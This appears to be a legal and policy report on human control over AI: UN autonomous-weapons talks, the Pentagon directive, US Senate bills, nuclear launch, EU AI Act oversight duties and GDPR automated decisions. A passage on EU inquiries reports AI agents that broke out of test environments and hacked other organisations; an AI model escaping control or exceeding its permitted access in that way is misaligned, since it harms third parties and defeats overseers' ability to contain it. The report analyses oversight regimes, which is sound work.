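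The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the expected effects of an attack that it would comply with the laws of war. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that under this wording, a determination made in good faith could become a substitute for control. Suppose a commander studies a valley at dawn, finds no civilians there, and sends a drone to hunt armoured vehicles in it for six hours. If a column of refugees enters the valley at noon, the commander's determination at dawn would still satisfy the proposal, even if no one could call the drone back.

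Norway raised the same problem from existing law. The 1977 protocol requires constant care to spare civilians, so a commander may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway and Ireland therefore wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment while the system operates. Singapore considered this impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that its wording did not demand constant control, only that someone be able to apply a judgment to the weapon at the moment the law requires one. This seems to meet most of Singapore's objection, because a rule can sensibly require reassessment from the commander, who has hours to notice the refugees, but not from an air defence crew with two seconds.

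The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, took a middle position. It argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. People would control the effects by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration, and by keeping the ability to switch the weapon off. The ICRC called these measures a minimum, and noted that the draft set no figure for the maximum area or duration. Israel wanted to put the words "where appropriate" before the list, and Canada did not regard the measures as obligations that must all be met.

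An earlier draft mentioned limits on the number of attacks a system may carry out, but the chair's proposal dropped this and relied on the broader phrase "scale of operation". Norway and Nigeria wanted the explicit mention restored. If a drone had to stop for fresh authorisation after two attacks, someone would look at the area again before the third. An inspector could also check compliance with a two-attack limit much more easily than whether control had been "context-appropriate".

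### What the talks produced in 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Judging by a statement Turkey made shortly before the adoption, recorded in another United Nations transcript, the report kept the new word order. Turkey said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was more favourable about the result because the report affirms the need for human control and judgment, but it criticised Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text.

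The report also characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the definition by describing a weapon that can choose its own targets as only an aid to gunners.

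The chair also distinguished a group of targets from a class of targets. If an officer picks out four particular tanks at a crossroads and the weapon only has to reach them, a human has selected the targets. If the officer tells the weapon to attack tanks and it decides which objects in the valley are tanks, the weapon has selected the targets, which makes the system autonomous even though a human gave the order.

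In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the definition is too loose in another respect. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would have excluded a weather station whose data a missile battery can use but does not need. The new wording requires only that the components operate together. Modern forces connect many sensors and computers to many weapons, and the combination used in an attack varies with the situation. Under a literal reading, a surveillance camera that might one day supply a target could be part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review as such. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

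States were to decide what to do with the report at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Support for negotiating on the basis of the text had grown from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, and Human Rights Watch counted 76. But the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to US and Russian opposition, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as blocking formal negotiations. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

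Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Doing so would avoid the veto, but the states that build most of the weapons would probably not sign.

### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

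US officials prefer the term "judgment" because control doesn't guarantee it. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, they argued that an operator who controls every function of a weapon but presses the button by reflex exercises hardly any judgment. A missile that steers itself gives its operator less control than one the operator has to steer, yet it may be more likely to hit only what the operator intended. Article 36 also had in mind the operator who presses a button by reflex, so the two sides agree about that case. They disagree about a commander who thinks carefully before switching on a weapon but can't affect it afterward, and so has exercised judgment but no longer has control.

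The same paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that suits every weapon. The directive is more exact about procedure:

- An *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches and can override it.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a chosen ship belongs here.
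- *Senior review* applies to most autonomous weapons. Three of the department's highest officials must approve a system before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it.
- *Testing* has to show that the system works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. It must also finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
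- A *waiver* by the deputy secretary of defense can dispense with the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not with the legal review.

The directive therefore doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Because it is an internal order, a secretary of defense can replace it without asking Congress.

### A ship under missile attack

The directive may require little at the moment of firing, as a warship's missile defence shows. Suppose eight missiles fly towards a destroyer just above the waves, at 300 metres a second. The curve of the earth hides them until they are about 24 kilometres away, which leaves 80 seconds before they hit. An officer who had to approve each shot in turn would have ten seconds per missile, including the time the interceptor needs to reach it.

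In another scenario, the captain switched the system to automatic mode that morning, after a warning of an attack. The crew set it to cover certain directions and to engage only objects flying fast and low towards the ship. When the missiles appear, the system ranks them and fires without asking for approval. An operator watches the screen and can order it to stop.

This is an autonomous weapon under the directive, with a human on the loop. People exercise judgment through the captain's decision to switch it on, the limits the crew has set and the operator's power to stop it. The system does not need senior review, because the directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

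The exemption is reasonable on the open sea, where almost anything that flies like a missile is one. But if the captain leaves the same mode on for a month in a strait full of fishing boats and civilian aircraft, the captain's original judgment no longer fits what the system may encounter. The directive requires the department to design the system so that people can exercise appropriate judgment, but "appropriate" is too vague to establish when a captain should switch it off.

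### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the bills that followed

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It considered current models too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court.

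Both sides' positions depended on Congress having written few rules of its own. Three Senate proposals would change this. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act (S.4113) in March, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act (S.4697), or *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), on 8 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee then added its own clauses to the draft of the annual defence authorization bill, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported on 17 June.

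| Subject | AI Guardrails Act | HALO Act | Senate defence bill, June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal force | No killing by autonomous weapons without human authorisation | A designated commander exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment"; commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Nuclear weapons | No launch by AI | No removal of humans from steps critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision | No launch by AI or autonomous technology |
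| People in the US | No mass surveillance with AI | No tracking of a person's location without a court order or other legal basis; no profiling based solely on the exercise of rights | No use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals |

The committee's draft would mainly write the directive's central phrase into law. A secretary could then no longer abolish the standard, but the destroyer's defences would meet it as easily as before. Slotkin's bill appears stricter, but its effect on the destroyer depends on whether switching on automatic mode counts as authorising the launches that follow. If it does not, the captain would have to approve every interceptor.

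The committee's clauses are also the most likely to become law, because Congress passes a defence authorization act every year and seldom passes standalone bills like the other two. But the two chambers have to agree on one text, usually in December, and their negotiators can rewrite or drop anything a committee has proposed.

The HALO Act is by far the most detailed. It copies much of the directive, including the two rounds of senior review and most of the exemptions, and adds several duties. The department would have to name a commander who answers for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to it. Systems would have to record how they selected targets and what their operators did, so that investigators could check attacks afterwards. The exemption for defending ships and bases would not apply where the system's field of fire includes densely populated areas or essential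 civilian infrastructure. The destroyer could use its automatic mode at sea without senior review, but before it could also use the mode in a harbour, officials would have to certify that the system can tell military targets from civilians in a crowded setting.

Some of the bill's drafting would cause trouble. It defines the *designated commander* as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, who may be an admiral ashore. It requires systems to wait for that commander's own review before using force against targets nobody has authorised. If a ship's crew had limited its defences to known types of missile and a new type appeared, the admiral would have less than 80 seconds to review it. The captain would avoid this problem by authorising a very broad class of targets in advance, which would leave the machine more discretion.

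The HALO Act's broader definition of an autonomous weapon creates another difficulty. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select *and* engage targets by itself, but under the bill it need only be able to identify, select *or* engage them. A missile launcher that identifies aircraft and then waits for a human to choose one would therefore be autonomous under the bill. Yet the bill also says that a semi-autonomous weapon may identify targets. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they cannot function as autonomous ones, so a strict reader could conclude that the exemption covers very little.

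The bill also addresses jamming, a common reason for giving drones more autonomy. If an uncrewed system loses contact, it must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator has not previously selected. If the operator had selected one particular tank, the drone could continue towards it but could not look for another. However, the clause mentions "general classes" of targets as well as individual ones, so an operator might be able to select "tanks" beforehand and leave a jammed drone free to attack any tank it found.

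Of the HALO Act's provisions, its testing rules come closest to addressing the problem of a person who presses the button without exercising judgment. The rules allow tests of whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation, but they require only tests of the hardware and software. The department could therefore show that a weapon works without checking whether its operators can reject what it recommends.

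### Nuclear launch

All three texts treat nuclear weapons separately, as existing law already does. The defence authorization act for 2025 declares, without attaching a penalty, that US policy is that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. This policy builds on the Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, in which the Defense Department promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. The HALO Act would turn nearly the same words into a prohibition.

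The United States and China have found it easier to agree on human control over nuclear launch than on autonomous weapons in general. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. The Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, but it is firmer because both governments published it. Neither is a treaty, and neither lets either country inspect the other's command system.

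A rule on nuclear launch is easier to write because it concerns one act, which in the United States only the president can order. The drafters don't need a word like "appropriate" to cover thousands of different situations. The act is also so rare that requiring a human doesn't interfere with ordinary operations. A destroyer may sink if it waits for approval, but a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate hours after an attack. Speed matters more to a government that fears losing its leaders or its land-based missiles in the first strike. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that was designed to pass on launch authority if the leadership had died.

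Perimeter also shows that "human control over the decision" can mean different things. Leaders could decide in advance that a machine will launch if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and nobody in the capital answers. A human would have made that decision, but perhaps months earlier, before anyone had seen the circumstances. The US wording excludes this better than the Lima statement does because it also requires human action in carrying out the president's decision.

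### AI advice to the person who decides

Most of these rules would allow AI to tell a president that an attack is under way, estimate its size and recommend a response. The president could still refuse, but might have only ten minutes to decide and no other source of information.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and partly because the system was new and he distrusted it. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov knew how the system worked and what a real attack should look like, but a president who reads only "attack confirmed, 99.99% confidence" lacks that knowledge.

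Such a figure can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 100,000. In a million nights it would raise about ten false alarms and one true one, so about ten in eleven alarms would be false, even though the system is right on 99.999% of nights. Human review helps only if the reviewer knows this and has other evidence to consult.

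The HALO Act and the posture review go further than the Lima statement because they also require a human in the steps that inform the president. But an analyst who forwards the machine's assessment unread would satisfy their wording. The United States seeks confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that detect the missiles in flight, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. If one AI system interprets the data from both, a single error could make them appear to agree. A rule modeled on this practice, which kept the two assessments separate until they reached a human, would protect the president's judgment more than one that merely puts a person between the machine and the president.

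## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duty of human oversight applies to other systems that it classes as *high-risk*. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The Act does not require human oversight of systems outside these annexes, however autonomous they are. Examples include an AI agent that only answers a shop's email and a bank's fraud detection software, which Annex III exempts from its entry on creditworthiness.

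Annex III of the Act lists hiring software as high-risk. Suppose a hotel chain receives 1,000 applications for 20 reception jobs. It licenses a tool that scores each application from 0 to 100 and shows a recruiter the best 50. The software company is the provider and the hotel chain is the deployer. The tool was trained on past hires and gives lower scores to anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. This hurts many people who stopped working to care for a child or parent. The software company cannot avoid the oversight duty by arguing that the tool only prepares a human decision, because the tool profiles applicants, and an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

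### What Article 14 requires of the design

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the duty's five paragraphs with the amendments of July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. For example, a recruiter must be able to supervise a hiring tool as it ranks real applicants, so careful testing before the sale is not enough.

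Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The penalty for career gaps is such a risk because it may amount to discrimination. Merely picking mediocre receptionists would not be. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter treating the score as final. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, so it is no substitute for better training data.

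Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A tool that sends rejections by itself needs closer supervision than one that sorts applications for someone who reads them all, though the Act sets no scale for this. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The software company might build a screen that shows the 950 low-ranked applications and instruct employers to read some of them. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe such measures.

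Paragraph 4 limits how much the provider can leave to its customers. It must supply the system in such a way that overseers have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- *Understanding* the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it goes wrong. The recruiter might need to know that the tool scores foreign diplomas unreliably.
- *Remaining aware of automation bias*, especially where the system gives recommendations to a human who decides.
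- *Interpreting the output* correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of being hired or a better application than 80% of the others.
- *Disregarding the output*, which includes overriding it, reversing it or not using the system at all in a particular situation.
- *Stopping the system* with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the hiring tool, this would mean holding all pending rejections, not deleting the applications.

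The clause on automation bias is the weakest of these because it requires only awareness. A warning on the screen might satisfy it, although a recruiter who has read the warning may go on trusting the score. The clause on disregarding the output is more demanding than it looks. If a recruiter sees only the top 50 applications and the software company provides no practical way to see the other 950, the recruiter can reject applicants the tool selected but cannot reconsider those it hid, and it is hard to see how the design complies.

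Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a railway station against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two reviewers will often make the same mistakes, because they are comparing the same two blurred photographs. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one false match in 100. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both would confirm one in 20.

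The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect. Article 26 still sets a weaker limit, which bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage.

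### What Article 26 requires of the employer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hotel chain to use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A recruiter who needs a director's permission to advance a low-ranked applicant probably lacks the necessary authority. Support plausibly includes time, although the article does not mention it. A recruiter with two working days to review 1,000 applications has less than a minute for each.

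The hotel must ensure that the data going into the tool are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls those data. For example, the hotel writes the application form. If the form has no space to explain a career gap, neither the tool nor the recruiter can distinguish an applicant who left work to care for someone from one who was dismissed.

The hotel must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool may endanger people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. If a recruiter notices that nobody with a career gap ever reaches the top 50, the hotel probably has such a reason. The hotel must also keep the system logs that it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

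Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A hotel that uses AI in hiring, for example, can decide whether one recruiter or five read the applications.

### Where a duty can fall between the two firms

A consultant who prepares companies for the Act writes in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many deployers see the necessary work as "the vendor's job". The table shows what each firm would have to supply for the hiring tool, and what may still be missing even if both have done some of the work.

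| Ability | Software company | Hotel chain | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool | Instructions that disclose its known weaknesses | Training on those weaknesses | Knowledge of how it performs on this hotel's applicants |
| Watch for automation bias | A warning, or a screen that hides the score at first | Enough time, and targets that do not reward speed | A check that recruiters still sometimes disagree with the tool |
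| Interpret the score | An explanation of what it means and what lowered it | A recruiter who knows the job | Evidence that recruiters read the score correctly |
| Disregard the ranking | Access to all 1,000 applications and a way to change the result | Authority to change it | A minimum number of low-ranked applications to read |
| Stop the tool | A control that holds pending rejections | Someone on duty who may use it | Staff to process applications by hand in the meantime |

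The lack of a minimum amount of review could matter most. Suppose that 40 of the 950 hidden applicants are strong candidates whom the tool marked down for a career gap. The software company instructs employers to review "a suitable sample" of low scores, and the hotel's recruiter reads ten. The chance that those ten include none of the 40 is about 65%. If the recruiter read 100, the chance of missing all 40 would be little more than 1%. Yet even with a sample of ten, the software company can argue that it identified an oversight measure, and the hotel can argue that it carried the measure out.

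Precise instructions would close the gap, because the hotel has to follow them. If the instructions required employers to read 100 low-ranked applications for each vacancy, a national authority could check whether the hotel had done so. But a software company that wants to sell a labour-saving tool has a reason to keep them vague.

### Power to intervene, not approval of every output

The Act does not ban autonomy as such. Article 14 allows for high-risk systems with different degrees of autonomy, and Article 5's list of prohibited practices covers harmful uses. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended that list to cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but not systems that act without supervision.

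Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each output. Baum and Laux read it as requiring a prepared person to supervise the system ("on the loop") rather than take part in each decision ("in the loop"). Under Article 14 alone, the hotel could let the tool reject 950 people automatically, as long as a recruiter could follow what it was doing, reverse individual rejections and stop it. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, may still forbid this. The two-person rule for biometric identification is different because it puts two people in the loop.

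For high-risk uses, however, Article 14 comes close to banning systems that nobody can correct. Kazakhstan's law permits such systems in principle, but a hiring tool whose rejections nobody could reverse would fail the EU's requirements that people be able to override and stop a system. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave some room for systems that must act faster than a person can. An implanted defibrillator that uses AI to detect a dangerous heart rhythm cannot wait for a doctor to consider each shock, and stopping it at the wrong moment could kill the patient. Its provider could argue that appropriate oversight means letting the doctor inspect its record and adjust its settings.

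### Does oversight have to work?

The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 could mean that oversight must achieve results, or only that the system must have the features that make oversight possible. On the second reading, the software company complies if it supplies an explanation of the score, a warning about automation bias, an override and a stop button. Paragraph 4 supports this reading because it concerns what overseers are "enabled" to do. There is also a practical argument for it, since the company has to comply before any hotel buys or uses the tool and cannot control how tired or hurried each hotel's recruiters will be.

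Features are also easier to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks of two kinds: controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure performance. All seven of its checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time, whereas five of the seven for technical robustness are tests. Three of the oversight checks concern whether users can consent to the AI, switch it off or set preferences, which has little to do with whether a recruiter would notice a wrongly rejected applicant.

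But suppose the software company tests two screen designs on the same recruiters. Both designs have the same buttons and warnings, but the recruiters notice 40 of 100 wrongly rejected applicants with one and five with the other. On the features reading both designs comply, which makes the word "effectively" redundant and fits badly with the aim of minimising risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes approaches ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective oversight is, and only the experiments would show the difference between these two designs.

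Judging oversight only by its results would go too far in the other direction. The Act does not state how many errors an overseer must catch, and under such a test the software company would be responsible for the results even if a hotel gave its recruiter ten seconds to review each application.

The wording best fits a requirement for real capability, which is stricter than the features reading but does not guarantee a result. Bauer (2026) takes this view in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, citing the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Under the draft, according to Bauer, a high-risk system remains high-risk if the person added to it cannot actually overturn its output. The guidelines interpret a different article, but they suggest that the Commission cares more about a person's actual power than their presence.

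Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, doubts that a regulator can verify such a capability, since it can observe only that someone was assigned and trained. That seems too pessimistic about the provider's side of the duty, because the software company could show in a test that trained recruiters with reasonable time notice and correct the tool's errors. The hotel would then be responsible for giving its own recruiters similar conditions. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duty does not apply yet.

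### Timetable, fines and who checks

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the hiring tool. For AI in Annex I products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act needs.

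Until then, the Act's main requirement for the recruiter's training is a general duty of *AI literacy*, which the Omnibus weakened. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take steps to help staff develop that understanding, according to the Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog.

Some systems may escape the duty for much longer. If the software company lawfully sells the first copy of its tool before the new date in December 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, and it will cause arguments about software that changes constantly. For example, the company might retrain the tool every month on new applications and claim that the design was still the same.

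A firm that breaches either article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit for large firms is the higher of the two figures, so a hotel chain with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. The limit for small and medium-sized firms is the lower figure. If the software company has a turnover of €4 million, it could be fined at most €120,000, even though it designed the tool and may have sold it to hundreds of employers.

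The Act provides for two kinds of *conformity assessment*: internal control by the provider, and assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body, and their providers can avoid using one by applying harmonised standards in full, once these exist. Providers of hiring, credit and education systems assess their own systems, and nobody outside the company has to examine them before they go on sale. Products under Annex I follow the procedures of their own safety laws.

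After the sale, different authorities may supervise the two firms. If the company that made the hiring tool also developed the general-purpose model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the hotel. A national official who finds that the hotel followed vague instructions would then have to ask the AI Office to deal with the company that wrote them.

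Providers that follow a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply, and such a standard could settle much of the dispute about features and results. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is working on standards for the Act. Buscemi and colleagues described these standards as unfinished in 2025, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported in summer 2026 that the work was continuing. No harmonised standard on human oversight appears to be in place yet. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14.

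### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Act's first major enforcement case concerns loss of human control, but it does not rest on Article 14. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which the Commission considers to include "loss of control", as Fortune (2026) reported. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

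The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies at the time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office's questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

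Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover the two incidents, because both took place during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to regard an agent as put into service because it had escaped, and that the law's drafters had never envisaged such escapes.

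A Commission official replied anonymously that the Commission would not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but it does not show that the Act grants it. The testing exemption ends when a provider supplies a model or puts it into service, and OpenAI did neither when its agents broke into another company's computers.

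Another argument against applying the exemption is that it excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents ended up in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as something a developer sets up outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and OpenAI had meant its test to be isolated.

The other argument seems stronger, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks in Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's *development*. This would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could accept that the tests themselves were exempt and still ask whether a company that sells powerful models in the EU had properly assessed the danger of developing them.

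That argument is strongest if the company later releases the model, or one closely based on it, and weakest if the company never deliberately releases the model. If Scannell's reading prevails, a developer could test such an unreleased model with no working means of stopping it, and the AI Act would not apply even if the model escaped and damaged companies in the EU. Those companies would have to rely on ordinary laws on hacking and compensation.

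## Rules against decisions taken solely by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about people that a machine takes alone. It may forbid a hotel's software from rejecting job applicants by itself, even where the newer AI Act's duty of human oversight would allow it. The article covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, whether or not its software counts as AI, and concerns individual decisions more than system design. The United Kingdom inherited the article and rewrote it in 2025. California adopted a narrower rule on discipline and dismissal in 2026.

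### The three conditions of Article 22

The article applies only if three conditions hold together:

- There must be *a decision* about a person.
- The decision must be *solely automated*, or in the article's words "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability.
- It must have *a legal or similarly significant effect*. A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. The GDPR's own examples of decisions it covers are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The choice of which shoe advertisement to show someone would normally not qualify.

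The EU Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, although the article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, could mean that a person has to object first. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also calls the article a general ban with listed exceptions.

The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

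A person who reconsiders an automated decision afterwards provides a safeguard under Article 22, but one who takes a real part beforehand removes the decision from the article altogether. This gives companies a reason to add a person in name only. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the vast majority of AI systems probably escape the article because some human is involved, and that the people affected may then learn little about how the decision was made. They overstate the loss, since people can request a copy of their personal data however the decision was made. But the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision do depend on the word "solely", so courts have had to settle how much a human must contribute.

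### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in court papers, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

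The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice. On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. It reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
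2. SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, and it was automated.
3. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.
4. A narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. The lender would have made the decision but could not explain the score, whereas SCHUFA could explain the score but would have made no decision.

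The fourth step is the most persuasive because it shows how two firms could split a decision so that neither owed the applicant an explanation. The ruling also explains why a clerk at the bank may make no difference. If the clerk refuses every applicant whose score is below 90, the score has already determined the outcome.

The court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another has clerks who study payslips and refuses 60. The same score would probably count as a decision at the first bank but might not at the second. SCHUFA cannot tell from its own software whether a score counts, because that depends on how its customers use it. After the judgment, it said most customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own.

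The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. It left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law provided a valid exception. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision. A mathematical formula alone is not enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

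### The Uber and Ola drivers

In SCHUFA, the human worked for a different firm from the one that ran the software. Eight months earlier, on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on cases in which the humans worked for the same firm that ran the software. Drivers had brought these cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and sued in Amsterdam because the companies' European businesses were based in the Netherlands.

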